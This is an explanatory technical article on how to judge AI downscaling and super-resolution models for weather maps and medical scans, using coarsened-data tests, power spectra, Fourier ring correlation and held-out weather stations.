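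In *Progressive Alignment Degradation Learning for Pansharpening*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a network on coarsened images from the WorldView-3 satellite and scored it repeatedly during training. On coarsened images, the output became more similar to the reference as training continued. But on the original images, which have no reference, a score for how well the output agrees with the two input images fell, and the output also looked worse. Zhao and colleagues blame the standard coarsening method, a Gaussian blur followed by discarding pixels, for teaching the network to undo a blur that the real sensor does not have. The curves alone cannot establish this, because they would look similar if the blur were right but the relation between scales changed.

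Researchers therefore tend to combine several kinds of evidence. According to *Full-resolution quality assessment for pansharpening* (2021), a thorough evaluation includes scores on coarsened data, scores on the original data without a reference, and inspection by eye. *On the validation of pansharpening methods* (2021) proposes coarsening less, because images at half resolution still resemble the originals, while those at a quarter differ so much that conclusions from them may not hold at full scale. In the half-resolution test, however, the output is finer than the reference, so the evaluator has to blur the output before comparing the two and cannot score its finest detail.

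Sinha and colleagues also tested weather networks on coarse input from a different source than the target, rather than a blurred copy of it. They paired ERA5 winds on a 30 km grid with a separate simulation of winds over two US regions, averaged to 6 km, and retrained their networks. The best network's squared error was 36% lower than that of interpolation, compared with 70% lower in the test on coarsened ERA5 data. The experiments also differ in region, grid and magnification, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the mismatch between simulations. The ranking carried over better than the size of the improvement. The same four networks led in both experiments, though a model that had been worse than interpolation on coarsened data moved up to fifth place. Medical researchers have also measured a gap between simulated and real low-field MRI scans.

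### Running a model at a finer resolution than it was trained on

Neural operators are networks designed to turn one function into another, such as a map of soil permeability into a map of water pressure. They can produce output on any grid. This led to hopes of zero-shot super-resolution, in which a model trained only on coarse simulations, which take less compute, produces accurate fine ones.

A grid can only represent patterns that are at least two cells long. To produce finer output, a model must therefore reproduce familiar patterns on a denser grid and also predict smaller patterns that the training data could not contain. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested these two abilities separately. It used a popular design, the Fourier neural operator, on three standard problems: Darcy flow (flow through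 porous material), the Burgers equation (which describes steepening waves) and turbulent flow.

To test the effect of a denser grid alone, they removed all small patterns from the Darcy data, trained on a 16 by 16 grid, and ran the model on grids of up to 128 by 128. Its outputs contained errors at small scales, where neither the training data nor the test data had any structure. To test the effect of smaller patterns alone, they kept the grid at 128 by 128 and trained on data with only large patterns. The errors grew as they added smaller patterns to the test data. When both the grid and the patterns changed, as in real use, the outputs had visible stripes. In the turbulent flow, the loss varied tenfold across test resolutions.

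Two proposed remedies failed. One penalizes the model during training when its output violates the physical equation, but this increased the test error at every penalty weight Sakarvadia and colleagues tried. The other restricts the model to the range of scales in its training data, but such a model produced no small-scale patterns, false or real.

Training on a mixture of resolutions did give good results. A mostly coarse dataset with a few fine examples worked well at all four resolutions and took up at least 96% less space than a dataset of only fine examples. But when the mixture contained only two resolutions, accuracy improved at those two and not reliably at the others. The remedy therefore needs some fine data at the resolution at which the model will be used, which users of a 100 m wind map lack.

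Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no design can solve the problem in general. Their counterexample is

$$G(v)(y) = f(y)\int_0^1 x\,v(x)\,dx,$$

where $v$ is the input, $G(v)$ the true output and $f(y)$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ at each grid point $y$. One example is enough to learn the signs at all points of the training grid. It contains no information about the signs in between. If the user makes the grid $m$ times finer, then for any method there is a pattern of signs that leads to an expected squared error of at least

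$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $a$ is the smallest magnitude that the input can have. The bound holds even with unlimited training examples. In an experiment with this kind of function, a Fourier neural operator trained on 128 points had a relative error of 0.7% on those points, 96% on a grid of 256 and 123% on a grid of 512. Returning zero everywhere would have given 100%.

Zero-shot super-resolution can work if the outputs are smooth enough. Subedi and Tewari require that any two values of an output $w$ satisfy

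$$|w(y_1)-w(y_2)| \le c\,|y_1-y_2|^{\alpha}$$

for fixed numbers $c$ and $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This condition, called Hölder continuity, limits how much the output can change over a short distance, and it has to hold for both the truth and the model. The error at a new point is then at most the error at the nearest training point plus the amounts by which the two functions can change on the way. For a regular grid in $d$ dimensions with $N$ training points per side, this gives

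$$E_{\text{fine}} \le 2E_{\text{train}} + 8c^2 d^{\alpha} N^{-2\alpha},$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{fine}}$ are the expected squared errors on the training grid and the finer grid. The last term does not grow when the user requests an even finer output. Only a denser training grid reduces it. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling $N$ cuts it to a quarter.

The theorem works because the values of a smooth function at the training points nearly determine its values between them. It therefore justifies filling in a temperature field over flat land more than adding gusts behind ridges. Coarse data also cannot show that a function is smooth, since the function can look smooth on a coarse grid and jump between the grid points. Subedi and Tewari demonstrate the effect of a jump with the Burgers equation, whose solutions can develop a sharp front. The relative error rose from 6% on the training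 grid to 16% and 20% on finer ones, with the additional errors concentrated near the front. Smoothness does not guarantee a good result in practice either. Solutions for Darcy flow satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition under standard assumptions, but Sakarvadia and colleagues found stripes. The theorem allows this because its last term can be large when there are only 16 training points per side.

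Sinha and colleagues ran the corresponding test on weather. They trained networks to turn 30 km winds into 6 km winds, then used them to produce 2 km winds, for which they had a reference simulation. The table gives mean squared errors in m²/s² for some of the methods.

| Method | Error at 6 km, as trained | Error at 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation only | 3.56 | 4.07 |
| SwinIR, a transformer network | 2.29 | 2.73 |
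| DUNO, a neural operator | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| DCNO, a neural operator | 2.47 | 4.66 |

Among the neural operators, DCNO was the best at 6 km and DUNO was the best at 2 km, where DCNO was worse than interpolation. Anyone who used the 6 km test to choose a neural operator for 2 km maps would have chosen badly. Rankings therefore do not always hold across resolutions, although Wald and colleagues found a stable one for three methods and a single doubling of resolution. SwinIR was the most accurate method at both scales, but it cannot produce 2 km output itself. Sinha and colleagues interpolated its 6 km map to 2 km, so the most accurate 2 km map contained no learned detail finer than 6 km.

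A more recent result looks more favourable, though it was tested only at coarse resolution. *Spherical Physics-informed Neural Operator with Multi-scale Coupling for Meteorological Downscaling* (2026) describes a network trained to double the resolution of global weather fields and then used to quadruple it. The network had the lowest average error among the neural operators compared, and the paper calls its extrapolation reliable. The finest grid in the test has a spacing of 1.4 degrees, about 156 km at the equator, so success there is weak evidence of success at kilometre scales, where mountains and storms produce much sharper changes. Beating other neural operators is also a modest achievement if an interpolated transformer can beat them too.

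### Moving a model to a region without fine data

The places that most need downscaled rainfall often have no radar, so developers train on one region and apply the model in another. They can test this beforehand by leaving a region with fine data out of training.

Harder, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Applicability and Location Transferability of Generative Deep Learning Models*, divided most of the globe into nine regions and trained 15 generative models, one for each region and one for each of six larger combinations of regions. The models turned ERA5 fields into rainfall on a grid of about 10 km, with the satellite product IMERG as the reference. The researchers scored ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the observed value. Lower is better, and for a single prediction the score equals the absolute error.

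Apart from five outliers, the models improved on interpolated ERA5 rain by 23–42%. A model transferred from another region typically did 3–25% worse than one trained on the target region itself. But models trained on low-lying regions sometimes failed completely in mountains. In the region that includes the Tibetan Plateau, a model trained on the region that includes Australia had a CRPS of 26.0 mm per hour, while one trained on North America had 0.092.

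The failure came from the terrain maps that the models received as an additional input. Without them, the Australian model's score in the Tibetan region improved from 26.0 to 0.136. In its training region, the model scored 0.071 with the maps and 0.072 without them, so a test there would have slightly favoured the version that failed in Tibet. But the North American model, whose training region has high mountains, was mostly better with the maps. An additional input helps only if the training data are varied enough for the model to learn how that input affects the weather.

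Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models*, found that the ranking of models can also change with the region. They trained models on Central Europe to turn 25 km weather fields into 5.5 km ones and tested them on Northern Scandinavia and on an area covering Iberia and Morocco. CorrDiff, which uses diffusion to add detail to a regression output, had an average temperature error of 0.60 K in Central Europe and about 1.48 K in both other regions. Some of that increase may be because the weather there is harder to predict, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no locally trained models. The change in ranking is more informative. For temperature and both wind components, CorrDiff had a better CRPS than an ensemble of simpler networks in Central Europe but a worse one in both other regions.

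*RainAtlas* (Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that lets developers test in advance how well models transfer between continents, at much finer resolution. It combines ERA5 with radar-based hourly rainfall on a 2 km grid for the United States, Europe and East Asia. The researchers trained models on one or two continents and measured how much worse they scored on the target continent than models trained there. The losses were often moderate. Averaged over the generative models, the CRPS changed as follows:

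| Trained on | Loss in Europe | Loss in East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.97% | 1.36% |
| The other foreign continent | 12.57% | 6.89% |
| Both foreign continents | 5.44% | 2.09% |

Lemaire and colleagues suggest that models trained on US data transfer best because those data cover the most diverse climates and come from a single, dense radar network. In transfer to the United States, a score of spatial structure became 5–6% worse when the diffusion model had trained on Europe or East Asia alone, but only 1.2% worse when it had trained on both.

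In some transfers, the score for spatial structure worsened more than the CRPS. Models trained on the United States lost 13% on the structure score in East Asia but less than 2% on the CRPS. Percentage losses can also make weak models seem to transfer well. One of the generative methods lost little outside its training region, partly because its CRPS was already poor within it. The three rainfall datasets also have different errors, so some of the measured loss may come from differences in the reference data rather than in the weather.

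All three RainAtlas regions are in the Northern Hemisphere and have many radars. The experiment cannot include the parts of Africa, South America and Central Asia where fine rainfall data are scarcest. A developer can check whether a target region's terrain and climate resemble those in the training data. This check would have given a reason not to use the Australian model in Tibet. But it compares only coarse conditions, and their relationship to fine-scale rain may still differ between regions.

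### What a pass allows one to say

Despite these failures, artificial coarsening has advantages that no other test combines. The evaluator knows the truth at every pixel, and so can see where and at what scale the errors occur. Repeating the test thousands of times takes little more than computing time. The evaluator can also change one thing at a time, as Sakarvadia and colleagues did when they separated the denser grid from the smaller patterns. Perfect-model tests of climate projections rely on the same advantages.

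The tests are also good at ruling models out. If a model cannot restore detail when the blur is exactly known and the landscape is familiar, there is little reason to trust it on a harder version of the task. This argument holds only if the test is an easier version of the real problem. The test would be unfair to a method that also corrects a weather model's biases, for example, because coarsened observations do not contain those biases.

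Passing a test on artificially coarsened data supports only the conclusion that the method restored detail of a certain size, in certain places, after a certain kind of blur, with a certain average error. The result also covers only the quantities that the evaluator scored. For example, the models of Saccardi and colleagues had low wind errors in Central Europe but still misrepresented how strongly the air there spreads out and rotates, which depends on differences between neighbouring pixels.

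Extending the conclusion to real use takes further evidence. Tests at several scales can show whether errors and rankings are stable, tests on withheld regions can show whether the model works on new terrain, and even a small set of real coarse and fine pairs can reveal that the artificial blur is wrong. Including interpolation in every comparison helps catch models that add detail but lose accuracy. Lemaire and colleagues tested on three continents but still advise against using such rainfall maps for warnings or risk decisions without local validation. Local validation is difficult in much of the world because, by their account, less than 15% of it has access to accurate rain-gauge data.

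## What do spectral checks show, and what do they miss?

Nobody has measured the wind on a 100 m grid, but meteorologists know roughly how much it should vary at that resolution. A map is suspicious if the wind hardly changes over 2 km of steep ridges or jumps at random from one pixel to the next. A power spectrum measures the amount of variation at each spatial scale. A spectral check compares only these amounts, so the output and the reference can show different hours or even different places.

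### From a map to an effective resolution

A Fourier transform writes a map $f$ as a sum of striped waves. For each wave $q$ it gives a complex number $\hat f(q)$. The size of this number is the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, determines where the crests lie. To compute the radially averaged power spectrum, one squares the sizes and averages over all $n_k$ waves of about the same wavelength, whatever their direction:

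$$P(k) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{ring }k} |\hat f(q)|^2.$$

The wavenumber $k$ is the number of wave crests that fit across the map. On a map 600 km wide, $k = 50$ means a wavelength of 12 km. The spectrum uses the squared amplitude of each wave, which discards its phase, so it contains no information about where anything is. In the two-pixel cell, the power at the fine scale is $d^2 = 1$ for either order of the pixels, and 0 for the regression output $(m, m)$.

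Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, use spectra to compare five global forecasting models. They take the energy $E(k)$ of the wind in the middle of the atmosphere and divide the forecast's spectrum by that of a reference:

$$R(k) = \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}(k)}{E_{\text{reference}}(k)}.$$

They define the effective resolution as the first wavelength, going from large scales to small, where $R$ stays below 0.5 for five wavenumbers in a row.

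The effective resolution of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, coarsened from 320 km after 12 forecast hours to 1,127 km after ten days. That of Huawei's Pangu-Weather went from 269 to 505 km. Both networks use each forecast as the input for the next and smooth it a little more each time. HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, stayed at 112 km, the finest wavelength in the comparison. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with neural networks, stayed at 315 km, the finest that its coarser grid allows.

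The effective resolution depends strongly on the threshold. For GraphCast's ten-day forecast, it is 702 km with a threshold of 0.3 and 6,672 km with a threshold of 0.9. The threshold can also change how models rank. After ten days, NeuralGCM resolves finer detail than Pangu-Weather at 0.5, but at 0.9 its effective resolution is 2,502 km, compared with 1,668 km for Pangu-Weather. Kasteleyn and colleagues prefer 0.5 partly because the result at 0.9 contradicts what they already believe about NeuralGCM. That may be sensible, but it means the ranking at 0.5 is not independent evidence for their belief.

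A single figure for effective resolution can also hide a fault at intermediate scales. *SwAIther-Precip* (Assouline, Koch and colleagues, 2026) turns global forecasts into rain maps of Switzerland on a 1 km grid. It reports an effective resolution of about 4 km for forecasts up to five days ahead, measured against a combination of radar and rain gauges. Yet the maps vary too little at scales of 20 to 100 km, which the paper attributes to an earlier bias-correction step that also smooths the forecast.

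### Blur, speckle and seams

Spectra are very good at detecting blur. In the 3 km fields of Fahad and colleagues, interpolating the coarse input leaves only 0.5–1.1% of the reference's power at wavelengths between 6 and 54 km. Their regression network reaches 27% for temperature, while individual members of the generative ensemble reach 67% for temperature, 88% for wind speed and 46% for rain. Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026), in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, find the same contrast between global forecasting models. At the finest scale in their comparison, two models that return a single best forecast have 24% and 47% of the reference's power in near-surface wind, while two generative models, ArchesGen and their own Mosaic, have 96% and 97%.

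Speckle shows up as too much power at the finest scales. Kasteleyn and colleagues find such an excess in long forecasts by FuXi, another neural network, and suspect artificial noise at the level of single grid cells. The effective resolution would not reveal this because it only measures lost power. Evaluators need to look at the whole curve or use a score that also penalises excess power.

Even a ratio of 1 can come from false detail. Zhdanov and colleagues built two deliberately flawed versions of Mosaic. One compresses the weather data onto a coarser internal grid before processing it, which turns patterns too fine for that grid into false ones. The other predicts the change in the weather and adds it to the previous state, so fine-scale errors stay in the forecast and accumulate. At the finest scale, the flawed versions had ratios of 1.02 and 1.00, closer to the ideal than the sound model's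 0.97. Their flaws show only in the shape of the curve, which rises again towards the finest scales.

Seams between tiles are harder to detect. Many downscaling models generate a large map in tiles, and neighbouring tiles may contain different invented weather. When Fahad and colleagues generated tiles independently and blended the overlaps afterwards, they got seams and speckle. Blending also reduces variance in the overlaps, just as averaging an ensemble does. They now generate all tiles together and merge the predicted directions at every step.

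A regular grid of seams concentrates its power in waves that run parallel to the edges of the map. A ring at $k = 50$ contains about 300 waves, of which only four point exactly along the two axes, so the radial average dilutes the seams' signal. Inspecting the map and its two-dimensional spectrum before averaging helps. *IPSL-AID* (Kingston, Boucher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spectra of its global downscaling model closely follow the reference, although the boundaries between the model's blocks remain visible in global maps.

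### The right amount of detail in the wrong place

Suppose the true field is $\sin x$ and a model returns $\cos x$. The two waves have the same wavelength and amplitude, so their power spectra are identical. But the crests of one lie where the other passes through zero. The mean squared error is

$$\overline{(\sin x - \cos x)^2} = \overline{1 - \sin 2x} = 1,$$

where the bar denotes an average over whole wavelengths. Each wave has a variance of 1/2, so the error is twice the variance of either. A flat field of zeros has an error of only $\overline{\sin^2 x} = 1/2$. It contains none of the detail and still scores twice as well.

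Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong valley is penalized twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that did not happen, while a forecast without a storm is penalized only once. If the model's wave is shifted by an angle $\varphi$, the error is $1 - \cos\varphi$, which is below the flat field's 1/2 only when the shift is less than 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. The ensemble members in Fahad and colleagues add patterns with wavelengths of 6 to 54 km. To beat a flat field at those scales, a model would have to place the patterns to within 1 to 9 km, starting from input cells about 25 km wide.

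Squared error also rewards a model for weakening detail that it is unsure about. Let the truth have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the model's pattern have the same variance and a correlation $\rho$ with the truth. If the model multiplies its pattern by $a$, the error is

$$\sigma^2(1 - 2a\rho + a^2).$$

This is smallest at $a = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best strategy is to draw every feature at half strength, which leaves a quarter of the true power. A low power ratio in a regression model may therefore reflect how little of the detail the input determines, rather than poor training.

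Even if a generative model samples perfectly, a single output should have a larger error than an average of several. The truth and the output are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice its variance. For the average of ten outputs, the expected squared error is only 1.1 times the variance. The root-mean-square error of a single output should therefore be $\sqrt{2/1.1} \approx 1.35$ times that of the average. Kingston and colleagues measured errors of 0.71 K for a single output and 0.52 K for the average, a ratio of 1.37. For the west–east wind, the errors were 0.79 and 0.62 m/s, a ratio of 1.27. Both ratios are near 1.35, so the single output's larger error is about what one should expect even from a good sampler.

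Blau and Michaeli named this conflict the perception-distortion tradeoff in a 2018 paper. Distortion is the average error against the true image. Perception, in their sense, is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, even if no output matches its own true image. They proved that beyond some point a method can improve one only by worsening the other. In the two-pixel cell, a model that returns $(m + a, m - a)$ or the reverse at random has an expected squared error of $1 + a^2$ per pixel. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 makes the cells fully realistic but doubles the error. The conflict disappears if the input determines the order of the pixels, because the realistic answer is then also the accurate one.

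Users can adjust this tradeoff after training. Fahad and colleagues offer an optional adjustment that strengthens waves shorter than 40 km by up to 30%, to bring them closer to a typical spectrum from the training period. It improves the texture of the members and widens the ensemble's range for rain, which was too narrow. But it raises the error of the ensemble average by 6.5% for surface pressure and 2% for wind speed. The adjustment adds no information about where gusts belong, so the improved spectrum is not evidence that the detail is right. Developers can also train a model to match a spectrum, which makes a match even less informative.

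Pixel errors alone are also a poor test of detail, because they favour blur. One compromise is to compare neighbourhoods instead, as the fractions skill score does. It compares the share of pixels with heavy rain in squares of a given width, so a small displacement barely lowers the score. Fahad and colleagues got mixed results with it. For rain above 10 mm per hour in squares 98 km wide, individual members scored 0.50 and the interpolated input 0.44 (1 is perfect). But for rain above 5 mm per hour in squares 51 km wide, the interpolated input beat the ensemble average by 0.55 to 0.48, because its smooth rain areas were in better places. On a spectral check, interpolation would have done far worse in both cases.

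Spectra can miss local structure as well as position. If the waves in a weather map keep their strengths but are given random phases, the spectrum stays exactly the same, but no recognisable front or storm remains, because a sharp front needs many waves whose crests line up. In Fahad and colleagues' work, the slope of the members' spectra follows the reference nearly to the grid scale, yet a temperature front that is 9.5 km wide in the reference is typically 29.6 km wide in the members. Missing power explains some of the difference, but the spectrum alone doesn't show that the front is about three times as wide as it should be.

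### Where the reference spectrum comes from

A spectral check needs less data than a comparison of maps, but it still needs a reference spectrum, and often nobody has measured one at the scales that matter most.

Theory can sometimes supply the expected spectrum at scales finer than the data. In both aircraft measurements and turbulence theory, the energy of winds high above the ground falls roughly as $k^{-5/3}$ at scales below a few hundred kilometres, so halving the wavelength reduces the energy per wavenumber to about 31% of its previous value. A developer could fit this power law to the scales with good data and extend it to the finer ones. The law is less useful near the ground, where ridges and coasts shape the wind, and it does not cover other variables. The humidity spectra in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, for example, lack the smooth power-law shape that wind has.

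Another option is to use a reference spectrum from a different place or time. *Spatiotemporal Satellite Image Downscaling with Transfer Encoders and Autoregressive Generative Models* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) sharpens a 25-year record of desert dust in the air from about 50 km to 7 km. Its fine-scale reference is a simulation that covers only June 2005 to May 2007. Outside those two years, it checks the output with semivariograms, which plot how much two points typically differ against the distance between them and contain much the same information as a power spectrum. This check can show that the dust maps keep a plausible texture, but it assumes, without testing, that the texture of dust stayed the same for 25 years. Using a spectrum from another region similarly assumes that the two regions have the same texture, and a spectrum from a plain would make a correct wind map of the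 Alps look too rough. An average spectrum also fits few individual days, since a thunderstorm has more fine detail than a calm morning.

The reference is usually a simulation or an analysis, which has its own effective resolution. Kasteleyn and colleagues show how much this matters by repeating their evaluation with a second reference. Their main reference is ERA5, on which most of the neural networks were trained. The second is the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its HRES forecasts, which contains more fine-scale energy than ERA5. The table gives the spectral residual, the typical difference between the logarithms of the model's spectrum and the reference's, where 0 is a perfect match.

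| Model | 12 hours, ERA5 | 12 hours, HRES analysis | 10 days, ERA5 | 10 days, HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.45 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 2.61 |
| GraphCast | 1.41 | 2.05 | 2.37 | 2.97 |
| FuXi | 1.13 | 1.65 | 2.55 | 2.78 |

NeuralGCM looks best when compared with ERA5, while HRES seems to produce excess energy. Against the more detailed analysis, HRES is best and the excess disappears. GraphCast and FuXi also swap places at ten days. The analysis is not a neutral reference either, because each HRES forecast starts from it. But with both references, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lose fine detail as the forecast gets longer, and their effective resolutions hardly change with the reference. Trends within one model depended less on the choice of reference than the ranking of models did.

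### Correlating two images scale by scale

Fourier ring correlation (FRC) keeps the phases that the power spectrum discards. For two images $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the same object, it is

$$\text{FRC}(k) = \frac{\sum_{q\in k}\hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q\in k}|\hat f_1(q)|^2\;\sum_{q\in k}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}},$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate and the sums run over the waves in ring $k$. Fourier shell correlation (FSC) is the same quantity for three-dimensional volumes, with spherical shells in place of rings. A value of 1 means that the patterns at that scale coincide, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The sine and the cosine have an FRC of 0 at their common wavelength, and a wave shifted by $\varphi$ has $\cos\varphi$.

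The denominator divides out the overall strength of each ring, so doubling all the fine detail in one image leaves its FRC unchanged. A faint copy of the truth without any noise would even have an FRC of 1. Real images do contain noise, and FRC then measures the amount of shared detail relative to it. If both images contain the same signal with power $S$ and independent noise with power $N$, the expected correlation is about

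$$\text{FRC} = \frac{S}{S+N}.$$

FRC tests whether detail is in the right place and stands out from the noise, but checking the detail's absolute strength still requires a spectrum.

Microscopists use FRC to estimate resolution. They take two images of the same object, plot the correlation against scale and look for the point where it falls below a threshold. Some use a fixed value such as 0.5. Van Heel and Schatz proposed the half-bit threshold in 2005, which asks for half a bit of information per Fourier component in the average of the two images. In their formula, half a bit corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. Averaging two images halves the noise power, so each image alone needs a ratio of 0.207, which gives an FRC of $0.207/1.207 \approx 0.17$. Rings with few waves can correlate by chance, so the full threshold depends on the number $n$ of independent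 waves in the ring:

$$T(n) = \frac{0.2071 + 1.9102/\sqrt n}{1.2071 + 0.9102/\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 waves the correlation has to exceed 0.31, and with 10,000 waves 0.19.

All of this depends on the two images being independent. FRC treats anything that they share as signal. Suppose the images come from separate scans, but the same network sharpens both and adds the same invented detail with power $H$. The correlation becomes

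$$\text{FRC} = \frac{S+H}{S+H+N}.$$

If the scans contain no real signal at this scale ($S = 0$) and $H$ is nine times $N$, the FRC is 0.9, which passes any usual threshold. In the two-pixel example, a model that always puts the stronger wind on the left gives the same answer for two noisy measurements of a cell. Its outputs correlate perfectly even though half of them are wrong, because the test measures how repeatable the network is. Shared assumptions can also mislead without a network. For example, when microscopists align images of pure noise to a template, the average comes to resemble the template.

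A better test compares the output with a measurement that never passed through the network, such as one from a second scanner. Invented detail then lowers the correlation because it appears only in the output.

### Checking a scan patch by patch

A correlation over a whole image can be high even if the image contains a small false lesion, because the rest of it is correct. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration therefore compute FRC in small patches. Their method, scanning FRC, compares each patch of a network's output with the same patch of a reference from a complete scan. It flags the patch if the correlation falls below a threshold at too low a frequency.

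The method concentrates on intermediate scales because almost any two patches match at the largest scales, and noise makes even two complete scans of the same patient differ at the smallest. Kc and colleagues used examples to set the limit for what counts as "too early". For CT, they marked three kinds of false structure in five images after consulting a medical officer, and set the limit so that the method would catch them. For MRI, they tuned the limit on one image, using a map of hallucinations calculated from the null space. Both limits were about 32% of the highest frequency the pixels can represent.

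The CT test used 188 images from one patient, reduced fourfold in resolution and restored by two generative networks. It included smooth images like those in the training data and sharper ones that the networks had not trained on. The five tuning images came from the same patient, which makes it a weak test of whether the settings carry over to others. Out of 12,032 patches in each set, the method flagged the following shares:

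| Method | Smooth images | Sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 7.5% |

For SRGAN, this amounts to 451 smooth patches and 787 sharp ones. One flagged error showed air in place of fat, which could mislead a radiologist because even a little air in the wrong place can be a warning sign. SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on two standard measures of image quality, yet the method flagged more of its patches. Kc and colleagues think SR-WGAN may hallucinate more or cause more false alarms.

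Interpolation has by far the highest rate, although it has no learned detail to invent, so most of its flags must mark missing or distorted detail. This fits Kc and colleagues' broad definition, which includes lost structures and excessive smoothing, but it means the rate is not a count of invented structures. Someone has to look at each flagged patch to see which kind of error it contains.

The MRI results follow the same pattern. In four brain scans that skipped two thirds of the measurements, the method flagged 43 of 196 patches restored by a U-Net and 60 in a plain reconstruction of the same data, without a network. It flagged 22 patches in the plain reconstruction with half of the measurements, and 2 with nearly all of them. The U-Net made up for some of the missing data, but by this measure its images were still worse than plain reconstructions from half of the measurements.

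A medical officer and the researchers reviewed the flagged MRI patches and found real anomalies in the overwhelming majority. However, both the method and the null-space calculation missed distorted folds and thickened grey matter in one brain region. The method also missed several false structures in one CT slice but detected them in the slices next to it.

The result also depends on the settings. Kc and colleagues tested a more advanced CT method that reconstructs an image from only 36 X-ray views. They found no hallucinations when they used the limit from the earlier CT test and 64-by-64-pixel patches. When they raised the limit to about 48% of the highest frequency and used 48-by-48-pixel patches, the check flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors there, including false dark bands and abnormal loops of bowel. A count of zero therefore means only that no patch fell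 below the chosen limit.

Scanning FRC can find small position errors that a spectrum would miss, but it needs a complete scan of the same patient. Developers can use it to test a network before release. A hospital that uses the network to shorten scans will not have the complete scan, so it cannot run the check on the images its radiologists read.

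## What can held-out sensors say about the detail between them?

Unlike a shortened hospital scan, a weather map in daily use usually has a few weather stations somewhere on it. If developers withhold some stations' readings from a model, they can later compare its map with measurements it wasn't trained on. How much they can learn about the rest of the map depends on which stations they withhold and how they use the readings.

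### Withholding stations, years and regions

The simplest holdout sets aside a random tenth of all readings. This makes the model look better than it is, because the other nine tenths include readings from the same stations. Suppose a garden station behind a hedge always measures half the wind speed of the open field next to it. A model trained on Monday's readings can predict Tuesday's by halving the forecast, although it has learned nothing about wind behind other hedges.

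Some forecasting methods deliberately learn the peculiarities of individual stations. Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025), in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching*, give their network a set of trainable numbers for each of 122 European stations, which can encode whatever is special about the site. That makes sense for forecasts at those stations but does not help anywhere else. Shah and colleagues found a network doing this unintentionally while testing Vernier, which maps temperature and dew point as well as wind. A competing network learned its own summary of the land around each station and began to recognise individual training stations by that summary.

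Withholding whole stations prevents this, but a test station may still be across the road from a training station. Shah and colleagues therefore divided the HRRR forecast area into 50 km squares and assigned each square, with all its stations, to training, validation or testing. They trained on data from 2017 to 2025 and tested on data from January to September 2026.

They also trained a version on stations from all squares, for comparison with operational forecasts. In 2026, its ensemble average had a mean wind error of 0.67 m/s, compared with 0.83 m/s for the version tested in withheld squares. Interpolated HRRR forecasts had similar errors on the two test sets (1.91 and 1.97 m/s), so the first test was hardly easier. Part of the improvement may come from training on more stations. Still, a developer who tested on stations used in training would report an error near 0.67 m/s to users whose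 valleys have no station.

Withholding the year mattered less. In the withheld squares, the error was 0.85 m/s in the training years and 0.83 m/s in 2026. But information from the future can leak in through inputs that seem unrelated to the weather. Vernier describes the land surface with numerical summaries of a full year's satellite images. A March forecast that used the current year's summary would include information about that summer's crops, so the model uses the previous year's summary until September.

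The strictest test withholds a whole region. Shah and colleagues retrained the model without the Great Plains, and again without the cold deserts between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. Each time they also removed all stations within 20 km of the region, which is more than the width of the model's 14.4 km tiles. Vernier's temperature error had been about 26% lower than HRRR's in the withheld squares. It was about 22% lower in the deserts and only 12–13% lower in the Great Plains. There was no locally trained model for comparison, so some of the shortfall may reflect the region itself rather than the lack of training data from it.

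Duplicate stations can spoil a test even when the held-out split is careful. About 135 fire-weather stations are at one equipment depot in Boise, Idaho. Shah and colleagues excluded them from their test for the Pacific Northwest, where they would otherwise have supplied nearly a third of the readings.

### What a station measures

A station measures the weather at a point, while a map gives a value for a whole cell. The reading is

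$$y = c + r + n,$$

where $c$ is the true average over the cell, $r$ is the difference between the station's spot and that average, and $n$ is the error of the instrument. If $r$ and $n$ are independent and average zero, a perfect map still has an expected squared error of $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_n^2$. In the two-pixel cell, a station in the left pixel reads $m+1$ or $m-1$, so a perfect map of cell averages is always off by 1. Smaller cells reduce the mismatch, but even a 100 m cell can contain both a car park and a wood.

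Model output and sensor readings can also cover different lengths of time. Shah and colleagues compared Vernier with WOOF, a physics-based weather model run on a 120 m grid. In a trial on 50 tiles, averaging WOOF's output over an hour instead of using a snapshot lowered its wind error by 0.12 m/s. The snapshot contained gusts lasting about a minute, which the hourly station averages smooth out.

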